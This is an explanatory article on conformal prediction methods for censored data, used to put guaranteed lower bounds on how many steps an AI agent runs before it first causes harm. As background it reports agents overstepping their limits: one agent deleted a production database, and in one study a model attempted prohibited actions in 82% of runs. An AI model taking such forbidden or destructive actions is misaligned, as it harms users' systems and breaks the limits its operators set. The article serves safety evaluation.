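# Conformal lower bounds on the time until an AI agent causes harm, from censored data

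## Harm times, censoring and prediction with a coverage guarantee

Conformalized survival analysis is a group of statistical methods for predicting the time until an event from records that mostly stop before the event happens. Statisticians developed the methods largly for medicine, where the event may be a patient's death and the records stop because the study ends. Evaluations of AI agents produce similar records. An evaluator gives an agent a task, lets it act for a limited time and notes when it first causes harm, if it does. Most runs end with no harm seen. From many such runs, the methods compute a lower bound on the time to harm in a new run, such as 120 steps. The time to harm should reach this bound with a probability the evaluator chose in advance, such as 90%. A poor prediction model makes the bound less useful but does not invalidate the guarantee. The guarantee can fail because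 of how runs end or because a new run differs from the old ones.

The theory comes mostly from work on patients and on simulated data, and researchers have only recently applied it directly to AI. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on the number of responses a language model gives to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Extending the bounds to agents that act over many steps is supported by argument rather than by experiment.

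### Harm time, survival function and hazard

An episode is one run of an AI agent on one task. Its harm time, T, is the number of steps, responses or hours until the first harmful event, whether or not anyone observes it. If an evaluator stops an episode at step 100 and the agent would have caused harm at step 140, the harm time is 140. The covariates, X, are what the evaluator knows before the episode starts, such as the prompt, the type of task and the tools the agent can use.

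Two functions describe the distribution of harm times. The survival function S(t) = P(T ≥ t) is the probability that an episode has no harm before step t. The hazard h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t) is the probability of harm at step t given no harm before it. Multiplying the conditional probabilities of avoiding harm at each step before t gives S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t − 1)).

In an invented example, an evaluator collects 1,000 episodes of a software agent, and harm is the agent's first forbidden deletion of data. Before each episode, a coin flip sets the step budget at 100 or 200. The agent does not know its budget, and for now an episode ends only when harm occurs or the budget runs out. If no budget cut episodes short, harm would occur before step 100 in 3% of episodes and before step 200 in 8%. Such harm is plausible, since one of the 22 reported incidents audited in *A Competing-Hazards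 Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) is an agent's deletion of a production database in July 2025.

In the example, S(100) is 0.97 and S(200) is 0.92. Among episodes that reach step 100 safely, about 5.2% (5 in 97) cause harm during the next hundred steps. The hazard averages roughly 3 in 10,000 per step over the first hundred steps and 5 in 10,000 over the second.

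Researchers have measured such quantities on real agents, though for a milder event than harm. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) offered agents a small reward at once or a larger one for waiting 20 steps, and treated the first premature claim as the event. Of 84,540 runs, 17.6% ended in a claim. The initial claim rate was 6.2%, so the hazard averaged under 1% per step for the rest of the run.

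The runs pool eight models and 64 experimental conditions, and pooling alone can make the average hazard fall over time, even if agents do not become less likely to cause harm after resisting for a while. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant hazard of 1% per step and the other half 0.1%. The average hazard starts at 0.55%. After 200 safe steps, most of the surviving episodes belong to the safer tasks, so the average falls to about 0.23%.

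Several analysts had fitted survival curves to AI agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths and concluded that the hazard of failure declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a broad family of such curves also arises when every task has a constant hazard and the tasks differ only in difficulty. Repeated runs of the same task can help distinguish the two explanations. In public data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, these runs gave no clear sign of a declining hazard for any model, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the deletion example, the pooled hazard rises, which mixing constant hazards cannot produce, so at least some episodes there must grow riskier as they go on. A conformal bound assumes no shape for the hazard, so its validity does not depend on which explanation is right.

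### The clock and the event

A harm time means little until the evaluator has fixed the unit it is measured in. 120 steps take two hours for an agent that takes one step a minute, but two minutes for an agent that takes one a second. An agent that waits overnight for a build to finish takes hardly any steps in those hours. Bouke found 17 different units in the 102 evaluations, from the tool call to the wall-clock minute, and notes that hazards per tool call, per turn and per minute cannot be compared. Zhao uses another unit, the minutes a human would need for the task. To get a hazard per human minute, one has to assume that a task of t human minutes behaves like the first t minutes of a longer task.

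Davidov and colleagues measure the harm time T in responses. In the simplest case, every response to a prompt is unsafe with the same probability p, independently of the others. The hazard is then constant at p, T follows a geometric distribution, and S(t) = (1 − p)^(t − 1). If p is one in a million, the harm time is at least about 105,000 responses with 90% probability, while an evaluator who samples ten responses per prompt would find an unsafe one for roughly one such prompt in 100,000. Their guarantee allows successive responses to depend on each other in any way, as the steps of an agent plainly do.

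The choice of event matters at least as much. An evaluator can count the first forbidden action that an agent attempts or the first one that takes effect. Bouke cites a study in which one model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%. Permissions and sandboxing block some attempts, so a bound on the time to the first effect depends on both the agent and its environment.

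A person or an automated check also has to recognise the event. Of the 87 evaluations in Bouke's audit that recorded out-of-scope effects or violations of the task's specification, 39 relied on the state of the environment, 21 on a judge and 23 on both. In the language-model work, T is the first response that an automatic audit function labels unsafe. If the function misses half of the unsafe responses at random, a small hazard appears half as large as it is, and the typical harm time appears about twice as long. Later calibration doesn't correct this, because the labels in the calibration episodes miss unsafe responses in the same way.

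### Censoring

The censoring time, C, is when observation of an episode ends for a reason other than harm. The evaluator sees whichever of T and C comes first. When C comes first, the harm time is censored, and the evaluator knows only that the agent had caused no harm by time C. The claim experiment is an extreme case, since 82.4% of its runs reached step 20 with no event.

How an episode ends determines what the evaluator knows about the censoring time C. Suppose an agent with a budget of 100 steps deletes a protected file at step 40. The episode stops there, but the evaluator knows that observation would have lasted until step 100. This is Type I censoring, in which the censoring time is known for every episode, including those in which harm came first. *Deep Copula-Based Survival Analysis for Dependent Censoring with Identifiability Guarantees* (2023) gives the narrower textbook definition,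 in which every subject has the same specified follow-up time. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021), which brought conformal methods to censored data, lets the time vary between subjects and requires only that it be known.

Now suppose that episodes have no budget and end when the sandbox crashes. If the agent deletes the file at step 40, we don't know when the sandbox would have crashed. The record holds the covariates, the earlier of the two times and a mark for which one it was. This is called general right censoring, and it is usual in medicine, where a patient who died might otherwise have left the study on some unknown date. *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) extends conformal bounds to this setting. Under Type I censoring, an evaluator can pick any step, say 150, and list the episodes whose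 budget reached it. The evaluator can't make that list with crashes, because an episode that ended in harm before step 150 has no recorded crash time.

Some evaluations record too little for either case. For 79 of Bouke's 102 evaluations, the published results do not distinguish running out of budget from failing the task, so a reader cannot tell which episodes were still running when observation ended.

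Both settings usually assume conditionally independent censoring, meaning that among episodes with the same covariates, the censoring time gives no information about the harm time. The coin flip satisfies this assumption by design. An evaluator who halts episodes that have begun to look dangerous violates it, because the episodes stopped early are then the ones where harm was near.

The Kaplan–Meier estimator is a standard tool that handles censoring well for a single group of similar episodes. It estimates the hazard at each step by dividing the number of harms by the number of episodes still under observation, then multiplies together one minus each hazard to get a survival curve. But it needs enough harms in every group, which, as Candès and colleagues point out, limits it to a handful of groups. Prompts and tool sets come in far more combinations than that. A regression or machine-learning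 model can predict harm times from the covariates, but there is no guarantee that its predictions are right.

### Why a lower bound

A lower predictive bound is a number L(X), computed from the covariates, that satisfies

P(T ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

The left-hand side is the coverage, and α is the permitted miss rate. With α = 0.1, harm should come earlier than the bound in at most one new episode in ten, on average over episodes, though not necessarily for each task. A bound of 120 covers 119 harm-free steps, since the bound still holds if harm comes at step 120. Someone who knew the true distribution of T given X would report its α-quantile, the latest step before which harm comes with probability at most α.

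An operator can act on a lower bound on the time to harm, T, because it indicates how long an agent may run before somebody should look at its work. An upper bound, such as "harm will come by step 5,000 with 90% probability", doesn't justify letting the agent run for any length of time. Censored episodes also still provide evidence for a lower bound. An episode that passes 200 steps without harm is firm evidence that T exceeds 200, but it puts no upper limit on T. Candès and colleagues add that a low bound may reflect either high risk or scarce data about similar cases, and that both deserve a decision-maker's attention. *Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (2024) argues instead that two-sided intervals are more informative for medical decisions. That is plausible for a patient planning the years ahead, but much less so for deciding whether to let an agent run unattended.

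A lower bound of zero steps is always valid, so the difficulty is making the bound as high as the data allow while keeping it valid.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the output of any model into a bound with guaranteed coverage. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes split conformal prediction as the most widely used version. This version is easiest to follow when every harm time is recorded. For a lower bound, it works as follows.

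1. Divide the episodes into two parts. On one part, fit any model that predicts an early harm time q(x) from the covariates, for instance the step before which it expects harm in 10% of such episodes.
2. Treat the n episodes of the other part as the calibration set. Give each a score V = q(X) − T, the number of steps by which harm came sooner than predicted.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank k, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call it V*.
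4. For a new episode with covariates x, report L(x) = q(x) − V*.

*Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2023) uses this score for its baseline method. If the model predicts 150 steps for a new task and V* is 30, the bound is 120. If the model was too cautious on the calibration set, V* can be negative, and the procedure then raises the model's predictions.

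The guarantee assumes that the n calibration episodes and the new one are jointly exchangeable, meaning that every reordering of them has the same joint distribution (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a fixed pool of tasks. Updating the agent between evaluation and deployment can break exchangeability, and so can a memory that persists across episodes, if the agent behaves differently in its thousandth run than in its first.

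The proof assumes that the episodes are exchangeable and that no scores tie. The model was fixed before anyone looked at the calibration set, so the n calibration scores and the new episode's score are exchangeable too. The new score is therefore equally likely to hold any of the n + 1 ranks in the combined list. It is at most V*, the k-th smallest calibration score, exactly when its rank is k or lower. This has probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. The bound T ≥ q(X) − V* holds exactly when the new score is at most V*, so it also holds with probability at least 1 − α.

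Ties occur when time is measured in whole steps, but they can only raise coverage. The argument assumes only one thing about the model, that it was not trained on the calibration episodes. If it had been, their scores would tend to be better than the new episode's score, and the new score would no longer be equally likely to take each rank.

With 1,000 calibration episodes and α = 0.1, using n + 1 instead of n raises the rank from 900 to 901. Rank 901 gives a coverage of 901/1,001, just above 90%, while rank 900 would fall just short. If the rank exceeds n, no score has that rank and the bound drops to zero, so a nonzero bound requires at least 9 calibration episodes for 90% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%.

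Suppose the evaluator in the deletion example could watch all 1,000 episodes until harm, and used a model that ignores the covariates and predicts the same step for every task. The 90% bound would then be the 100th smallest harm time. About 80 harms come before step 200, so this bound would typically lie beyond step 200. The 95% bound would be the 50th smallest harm time, somewhere between steps 100 and 200. A better model would give higher bounds for safe tasks and lower bounds for risky ones, but would not raise the coverage.

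The actual records are less complete. About 500 episodes have a budget of 100 steps, and about 15 of them show a harm. The other 500 or so have a budget of 200 steps, and about 40 of them show a harm. That makes about 55 recorded harms and 945 episodes with no recorded harm time. If an evaluator dropped those 945, about 30 of the remaining 55 episodes would show a harm before step 100, so the evaluator would estimate the chance of a harm that early at over one half, when it is really 3%. Counting the 945 as harmless up to step 200 instead underestimates the harm rate, giving 5.5% rather than 8%, because about 25 of the short episodes would have gone on to cause harm between steps 100 and 200. With a permitted miss rate of 6%, the evaluator would then wrongly accept 200 steps as a valid bound. Because the evaluator knows the odds of the coin, they can correct for the shorter budgets by weighting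 the long episodes to represent the short ones too.

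## How a bound is calibrated when the censoring times are known

### The naive bound

The simplest way to use incomplete records is to predict the observed time, min(T, C), which every record contains. This is the earlier of the time of harm, T, and the end of observation, C. An evaluator can run split conformal prediction on the observed times as if they were harm times, which gives a lower bound on min(T, C) for a new episode. T is never smaller than min(T, C), so the bound holds for T at least as often. Candès and colleagues call this the naive bound, and it needs no assumption about why episodes end.

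The naive bound is also too cautious. In the deletion example, with a model that predicts the same step for every task, the 90% naive bound is the 100th smallest of the 1,000 observed times. About 30 harms occur before step 100, and about 485 episodes run out of budget at exactly step 100, so the bound is 100. But 97% of episodes would reach step 100 without harm, and the evaluator asked for only 90%.

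The naive bound can be smaller than the α-quantile of the harm time by any factor. Candès and colleagues show this with a harm time T that follows an exponential distribution with rate 1 and an independent censoring time C that follows one with rate b. The α-quantile of T is −log(1 − α), which is about 0.105 for α = 0.1. The earlier of the two times is also exponential, with rate 1 + b, so its α-quantile is −log(1 − α)/(1 + b). If b is 9, the naive bound is about 0.0105, a tenth of what it could be. Harm then comes before the bound in about 1% of cases instead of the permitted 10%, because most of the episodes that end before the bound are censored. For given covariates, the ideal naive bound is the time t at which P(T ≥ t) × P(C ≥ t) = 1 − α.

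### Why conditional independence alone does not help

One might expect the usual assumption of conditionally independent censoring to allow a better bound. Candès and colleagues prove that on its own it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 considers any procedure whose bound has coverage 1 − α for T under every distribution with conditionally independent censoring and continuous covariates. Under each of these distributions, the bound must also satisfy

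P(min(T, C) ≥ L(X)) ≥ 1 − α.

So a procedure that relies on nothing else can do no better than a valid bound on the observed time.

The proof turns the bound into a statistical test. Suppose someone could see the true harm time of a new episode, and rejected the hypothesis "T and C are independent given X" whenever harm came before the bound. If the hypothesis is true, the bound is valid, so this test rejects with probability at most α. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that with continuous covariates any such test is useless, because it also rejects with probability at most α when the hypothesis is false. Roughly, the reason is that no two episodes share exactly the same covariates, so any link between T and C in the data could come from both depending on X in some fine-grained way.

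In a second, hypothetical world, every censored episode would have caused harm at the moment observation stopped. The harm time there is min(T, C), which depends on C. The records are the same as before, so the procedure gives the same bound. By the result on tests, harm comes before the bound with probability at most α in this world too, which is the inequality above.

The theorem does not cover an evaluator who knows more than it assumes. Shah and Peters note that conditional independence becomes testable when the covariates take only a few values, because one can test within each group. It is also testable when the distribution of one of the two variables given the covariates is known. For censored data, it helps to know P(C ≥ c | X), the probability that observation lasts at least until time c given the covariates X. In medicine, this probability is often easier to find than the distribution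 of survival times. In a clinical trial with several sites, for instance, it may depend only on when each site recruited its patients.

Evaluators of AI agents can often know P(C ≥ c | X) exactly, because they can set step budgets by a coin flip or any other random rule that uses only the covariates. Davidov and colleagues have this control in their work on language models, where they decide how many responses to sample for each prompt. Its advantage is still untested for agents that act over many steps.

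### The cutoff method

Small censoring times lower the naive bound, so Candès and colleagues discard the episodes that have them. Their method has seven steps.

1. Split the episodes into a training set and a calibration set. Choose a cutoff c₀ without looking at the calibration set.
2. On the training set, fit any model that predicts an early quantile q(x) of min(T, c₀).
3. Keep only the calibration episodes with C ≥ c₀, which the evaluator can list under Type I censoring.
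4. Give each of these episodes the score V = q(X) − min(T, c₀). The evaluator always knows min(T, c₀), because either harm came before c₀ or the episode reached c₀ safely.
5. Give each of them the censoring weight w(X) = 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X).
6. For a new episode with covariates x, add an infinite score with weight w(x). Sort the scores and add up their weights from the smallest score upwards until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total. Call the score at that point η(x).
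7. Report L(x) = q(x) − η(x), or c₀ if that is smaller.

In the deletion example with a cutoff of 200, about 500 episodes have a budget that long, and 40 of them show a harm before step 200. The coin flip gave every episode the same chance of a long budget, so all the weights equal 2 and weighting changes nothing. With 500 episodes and a 90% target, the rule selects the score at rank 451, which belongs to the 50th smallest time. Only 40 of the times are below 200, so the 50th smallest is 200 and the bound is 200 steps, twice the naive bound. Its true coverage is 92%. If the evaluator repeated the procedure many times, about 6% of the repetitions would have 50 or more harms, and in those the bound would be slightly below 200.

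The guarantee in this example is exact. When the censoring time is independent of both the harm time and the covariates, the long-budget episodes are a random sample of all episodes, so the ordinary conformal proof applies to them.

### Why weights are enough

Budgets often depend on the task, and then the episodes that survive the cutoff are no longer a random sample. What makes the method work is that they differ from the rest in only one respect. Compare the joint distribution of covariates and outcome in the two groups:

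- all episodes: P(X) × P(min(T, c₀) | X)
- episodes with C ≥ c₀: P(X | C ≥ c₀) × P(min(T, c₀) | X, C ≥ c₀)

Under conditionally independent censoring, conditioning on C ≥ c₀ does not change the distribution of T given X. The last factor is therefore the same in both lines, and only the distribution of covariates differs, which is a covariate shift. The outcome has to be capped at c₀ rather than at C, because the observed time min(T, C) tends to be longer when C is longer, even among episodes with identical covariates.

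By Bayes' rule, the ratio of the two covariate distributions at x is P(C ≥ c₀)/P(C ≥ c₀ | X = x). The numerator is the same for every episode, so it cancels in step 6 and leaves the censoring weight.

Suppose half of the agent's tasks involve coding and half involve databases. The evaluator gives the 200-step budget to a random 80% of coding episodes but only 20% of database episodes. Harm would come before step 200 in 4% of coding episodes and 12% of database episodes, so the overall rate is still 8%. Among 1,000 calibration episodes, about 400 coding episodes and 100 database episodes have the long budget, and they show 16 and 12 harms. Without weights that is 28 harms in 500 episodes, or 5.6%, and an evaluator with a permitted miss rate of 6% would wrongly accept 200 steps. The weights are 1.25 for coding and 5 for databases. The weighted harm rate is

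(16 × 1.25 + 12 × 5) / (400 × 1.25 + 100 × 5) = 80/1,000 = 8%,

and the bound correctly drops below 200.

The weighted quantile comes from *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019). Suppose the calibration episodes and the new one are shuffled together so that nothing shows which is new. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a shift the probability is proportional to the episode's weight. The new score is therefore at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. Step 6 uses an infinite score in place of the new episode's score, which is not yet known. If the new episode's weight is more than a fraction α of the total, the quantile is infinite and the only valid bound is zero.

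Tibshirani and colleagues tested the idea on 1,503 measurements of aerofoil noise, resampling the test data so that its covariates differed from those in the calibration data. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test points on average, while intervals with the correct weights covered 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more from split to split because uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates this size as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. By this rule, the 500 long-budget coding and database episodes are equivalent to about 320 equally weighted ones.

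### Choosing the cutoff

No bound can exceed the cutoff c₀, so a higher cutoff allows higher bounds, but it also leaves fewer episodes and larger weights. The better cutoff therefore depends on the target. In the deletion example, a cutoff of 200 is clearly better at 90%. At 98%, the bound lies within the first hundred steps under either cutoff, at around step 67 if the early harms are evenly spread. A cutoff of 100 is then better because it uses all 1,000 episodes instead of 500.

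To choose the cutoff, Candès and colleagues set aside a quarter of the training set, run the whole procedure on the rest for each cutoff in a grid, and pick the one that gives the highest average bound on that quarter. Picking the cutoff on the calibration set would use the same episodes twice, but they prove that coverage would still be approximately right in large samples, provided that the weights are known and not too extreme and the list of candidate cutoffs is finite.

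The choice of cutoff also affects how large the weights get. If hardly any database episodes reach c₀, the few that do get very large weights, and the bound depends heavily on each of them. Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments have the same problem when doctors almost never give a treatment to some kinds of patient, and they can't do much about it, but an evaluator can lower c₀ until a reasonable share of every task type reaches it.

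*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* objects that the method predicts min(T, c₀) instead of T and that it requires the censoring time of every episode. The first objection matters little for a lower bound, because a valid lower bound on min(T, c₀) is also valid for T. The evaluator only gives up bounds above c₀. The second is a real restriction, and records in which the censoring time is unobserved because a harm occurred first need different methods.

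### When the weights or the model are wrong

If budgets did not follow a known rule, the evaluator has to estimate P(C ≥ c₀ | X) from the training set. This is usually easier than estimating the distribution of harm times, since every episode has a recorded censoring time and few have a recorded harm. Errors in the estimate cost coverage, but Candès and colleagues give a limit on how much. If ŵ are the estimated weights and w the true ones, both scaled to average 1 over the episodes with C ≥ c₀, then coverage is at least

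1 − α − ½ E|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

Suppose the evaluator believes that 75% of coding tasks and 25% of database tasks have a long budget, when the true shares are 80% and 20%. The formula then allows a loss of up to 7 percentage points, which is the worst case over all possible harm times. In this example, the estimated harm rate before step 200 moves only from 8% to 7.4%.

There is a second line of defence. Coverage also approaches at least 1 − α if the weights are wrong but the model of harm times is right. This property is called double robustness. In the version that Candès and colleagues prove, coverage reaches the target as the training and calibration sets grow, if at least one of two conditions holds:

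- The average error in the estimated value of 1/P(C ≥ c₀ | X) goes to zero.
- The average error in the model's α-quantile goes to zero, even after multiplication by the censoring weight. In addition, the distribution of harm times near that quantile has no gaps or spikes.

In both cases, extremely large weights must be rare enough. (Formally, the true and estimated weights need a finite moment of order slightly above one.)

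The first condition is sufficient because correct weights give a valid bound with any model. For the second, suppose the model's quantile is exactly right and lies below the cutoff. Then the score V = q(X) − min(T, c₀) is zero or less with probability 1 − α at every value of the covariates. Reweighting the episodes changes how much each task type counts, but every type has the same share of scores at or below zero. The weighted quantile η(x) is therefore close to zero under any weights, and the bound is close to the model's prediction. That prediction is right for each task type, whereas the first condition guarantees a valid bound only on average across types.

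Harm times are counted in whole steps, so their distribution always has small spikes, and the second condition can hold only approximately for agents. This should matter little when no single step accounts for much of the risk. The choice of score matters more, because even a perfectly accurate model of the mean harm time can lack the second protection. The mean does not determine where the earliest 10% of harms fall unless the spread is the same for every task.

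Double robustness guarantees little when both models are moderately wrong, as is likely in practice. Gui and colleagues suggested looking for a guarantee in which the two errors multiply. *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* (2026) proves one for a different procedure, which combines both models to estimate coverage. The bias in that estimate is at most the product of the two errors divided by the lowest probability of remaining under observation to the end, so halving both errors cuts this limit to a quarter. All these results still assume conditionally independent censoring, and if that assumption fails, an accurate censoring model does not restore the guarantees.

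An evaluator who randomises budgets can skip most of this, because they know the weights exactly and the harm model affects only how high the bounds are.

### A different cutoff for each task

A single cutoff works badly when observation times differ greatly between tasks. Gui and colleagues give an extreme case in which half the subjects have a long censoring time and the other half a short one. A cutoff above the short time discards half the data, while one below it forces low bounds on everyone, including the subjects with long censoring times.

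Their solution is to let the cutoff depend on the covariates, and to use the candidate bound itself as the cutoff. They fit a family of candidate bounds f_a(x) that rise with a number a between 0 and 1, such as the model's a-quantile for each task. To judge a candidate, they look only at calibration episodes whose observation would have lasted at least until their own candidate bound. Among these, the evaluator can always tell whether harm came before the bound. The estimated miss rate is

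α̂(a) = Σ w_a(Xᵢ) 1{Tᵢ < f_a(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ} / Σ w_a(Xᵢ) 1{f_a(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ},

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and w_a(x) = 1/P(C ≥ f_a(x) | X = x). The procedure raises a for as long as the estimated miss rate stays at or below α, and reports the bounds at the last value. It stops at the first crossing because the estimate can wobble, even though the true miss rate can only go up as the bounds rise.

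In the coding and database example, suppose the permitted miss rate is 6% and the candidate bound is 200 steps for coding and 100 for databases. Of the 500 coding episodes, only the 400 with a long budget count. Each has weight 1.25, and 16 of them had a harm before step 200. All 500 database episodes had budgets long enough for the 100-step candidate, so each has weight 1. Suppose 22 of them had a harm before step 100. The estimated miss rate is then (16 × 1.25 + 22)/1,000 = 4.2%, which is below 6%, so the candidate passes. A fixed cutoff of 200 steps for both tasks would have discarded 400 of the database episodes and given each of the remaining 100 a weight of 5.

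Large weights can still occur when the model predicts long harm times for tasks with short budgets. Gui and colleagues also offer a version that limits the weights by capping each candidate bound at a time that a minimum share of similar episodes reach. This share is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of calibration episodes. For 1,000 episodes it is about one in seven, so no weight exceeds roughly 7.

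The adaptive version has a weaker guarantee than the fixed cutoff, which with known weights has exact coverage on average over calibration sets. The adaptive version guarantees that, with a chosen probability over the draw of the calibration set, coverage is at least 1 − α minus an error term. Even with 1,000 calibration episodes and perfect weights that never exceed 2, the formula allows a shortfall of almost 12 percentage points at 90% confidence. The adaptive version is also doubly robust, meaning that an accurate harm model can replace accurate weights. But an evaluator who wants to quote a number backed by proof may prefer the fixed cutoff, unless the calibration set is very large.

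### Results on simulated and real data

The simulations, none of which involved AI systems, suggest that the adaptive method performs much better than its theorem guarantees. They also show how ordinary survival models fail.

Candès and colleagues simulated four settings, with 1 or 100 covariates and a spread of log survival times that was either constant or varied with the covariates. For each setting they drew 200 datasets of 3,000 subjects, used half of each dataset to fit the model and half to calibrate it, and tested the bounds on 3,000 new subjects, with a target of 90% coverage. The Cox model, a standard regression model for hazards, missed the target in most cases, as did a second parametric model, three versions of quantile regression and a random forest. The naive bound reached the target but was often close to zero. Both versions of the cutoff method had almost exactly 90% coverage,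 and their bounds were fairly close to the ideal ones. With 100 covariates, coverage varied slightly between groups of subjects.

Censoring in these simulations was heavy. In the setting with one covariate and constant spread, the average censoring time was 2.5 units, while the median survival time ranged from about 7 to 15. The method still worked because a 90% bound concerns only the earliest tenth of events. The ideal bounds in that setting lie between about 1.1 and 2.3 units, and at least 40% of subjects were observed for that long. For agents, the quality of a bound should likewise depend on how many episodes last as long as the bound, and it shouldn't matter much if most stop well before a typical harm time.

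Gui and colleagues also tested six harder settings, in which survival times differed sharply between subjects, as did censoring times in four of them. Each setting had 100 datasets, with 1,000 subjects each for training and calibration and 5,000 for testing. The naive bound was again very conservative. With one covariate, the fixed cutoff's bounds were lower than those of the capped adaptive method, especially where subgroups differed most. With ten covariates, the fixed cutoff's results varied widely between datasets, while both adaptive versions kept coverage close to 90%. The uncapped version was unstable in two settings, which supports using the cap. The Cox model did well with ten covariates but fell short of 90% coverage in three of the four settings with one.

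Candès and colleagues also applied their method to real data from the UK Biobank, a large British health database. The data covered 14,861 people who had tested positive for COVID-19 before 21 January 2021, of whom 484 had died of the disease. The censoring time was the time from a person's positive test to 21 January 2021, so it was known for everybody, including those who died. The covariates were age, gender, body mass index, waist size and four kinds of existing illness. The target was 99% and the cutoff was 14 days.

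In the first tests, either the censoring times or the survival times were replaced with simulated ones so that the answers could be checked. Across 100 random splits, the cutoff method met its target in both tests, and the naive bound was too low. A parametric model did well with simulated censoring times, but its bounds were far too cautious with simulated survival times, even though its assumptions were correct.

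Most survival times are censored, so the real outcomes give only a lower and an upper limit on the coverage. The lower limit counts everyone whose observed time fell short of their bound as a miss, and the upper limit counts only the recorded deaths before the bound. The two limits were very close together, both near 99%. No bound exceeded 14 days, so the only doubtful cases were people who had tested positive in the two weeks before the end date. One weakness is that the censoring time depends on when a person fell ill. If treatment improved during the year, as Candès and colleagues point out can happen in such studies, people with short and long censoring times had different risks, and the independence assumption would fail.

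Gui and colleagues used the same bracket for 2,476 users of a mobile app, with up to three weeks of data on each. The event was the start of a user's fourteenth active day, and about 20% of the times were censored. Both adaptive versions came close to the 90% target. The fixed cutoff was slightly above it and varied more between splits. The Cox model and the random forest fell below it.

The bracket is much less informative when many episodes stop before the bound. For the 200-step bound in the deletion example, it runs from 46% to 94.5%, because only 460 of the 1,000 episodes reached step 200 safely and 55 showed a harm. An evaluator with randomised budgets can check the bound better by holding back some of the long-budget episodes from calibration and measuring the share that reach step 200 without harm, which should be about 92%.

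## How a bound is calibrated when only the first event is recorded

### Why the cutoff method fails

The cutoff method starts from a list of all episodes that would have been observed until the cutoff, including those in which harm came first. Under general right censoring, the evaluator can't make this list. Suppose the evaluator in the deletion example loses the record of the coin flips. The log still contains 30 harms before step 100, 25 harms between steps 100 and 200, 485 episodes that stopped at step 100 and 460 that stopped at step 200. The 25 episodes with later harms must have had the long budget. So did about 15 of the 30 with early harms, but the evaluator can't tell which. The true harm rate at a cutoff of 200 is 8%, but dropping all 30 gives 25/(25 + 460), or 5.2%, and keeping all 30 gives 55/(55 + 460), or 10.7%.

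One might instead calibrate on the 55 episodes with a recorded harm, because their harm times are known, and reweight them by their covariates. But an episode with harm time t shows its harm only if observation lasts that long, so the recorded harm times follow

P(T = t | X, harm recorded) ∝ P(T = t | X) × P(C ≥ t | X).

The last factor falls as t grows, so early harms are overrepresented even among episodes with identical covariates. Selecting on recorded harm therefore changes the distribution of harm times given the covariates, whereas a fixed cutoff changes only the mix of covariates.

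### Calibrating on the recorded harms

Davidov and colleagues use this selection anyway, because its error is on the safe side. Like the adaptive cutoff method, their focused calibration takes a family of candidate bounds q_a(x) that rise with a. It estimates the miss rate of each as

α̂(a) = Σ wᵢ eᵢ 1{Tᵢ < q_a(Xᵢ)} / Σ wᵢ eᵢ.

Here eᵢ is 1 if episode i has a recorded harm and 0 otherwise, and the weight is wᵢ = 1/P(e = 1 | Xᵢ). The evaluator again raises a as long as the estimate stays at or below α.

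The weights restore the original mix of covariates but leave the excess of early harms. For any candidate bound q, conditionally independent censoring implies that

P(T < q, e = 1 | X) ≥ P(T < q | X) × P(e = 1 | X).

Harm before q is at least as common among the recorded harms as among all episodes with the same covariates, because early harms are more likely than later ones to happen before observation ends. Focused calibration therefore tends to overestimate the miss rate and set the bound too low.

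The bound from focused calibration can be far too low. In the example, the estimate exceeds 10% just after the sixth recorded harm, so the bound is around step 20, while the naive bound on the observed times is 100. Focused calibration improves on the naive bound when early censoring is common among censored episodes and early harm is less common among harmful ones. Davidov and colleagues expect this in medical trials, where many patients drop out early.

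Fused calibration chooses between the two approaches for each value of the covariates. It adds the censored episodes with that value, with a weight of 1, if a classifier predicts that this will lower the estimated miss rate. A poor classifier lowers the bound but doesn't invalidate it, because both approaches overestimate the miss rate. In the example, fused calibration returns the naive bound of 100.

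An evaluator can do better by capping the harm time at 200, as the cutoff method does. The 460 episodes that reached step 200 safely then count as fully recorded, which raises the number of usable episodes from 55 to 515. The inequality still holds because the capped time is also independent of the censoring time given the covariates. Focused calibration now gives a bound of about 185 steps. This variant is supported by argument only, not by experiment.

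Like the adaptive cutoff method, both methods have a guarantee that holds in finite samples with high probability. Its error term grows with the size of the weights and the errors in them. Both methods are also doubly robust. The weights are comparatively easy to learn because every episode's record shows whether a harm occurred, but when harm is rare, the classifier has few positive cases and the weights are large. Without the cap, each weight in the example is about 18. With 1,000 calibration episodes and 90% confidence, weights this large make the error term greater than 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee. *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses another reweighting scheme to replace this kind of high-probability guarantee with an exact one for survival under different medical treatments.

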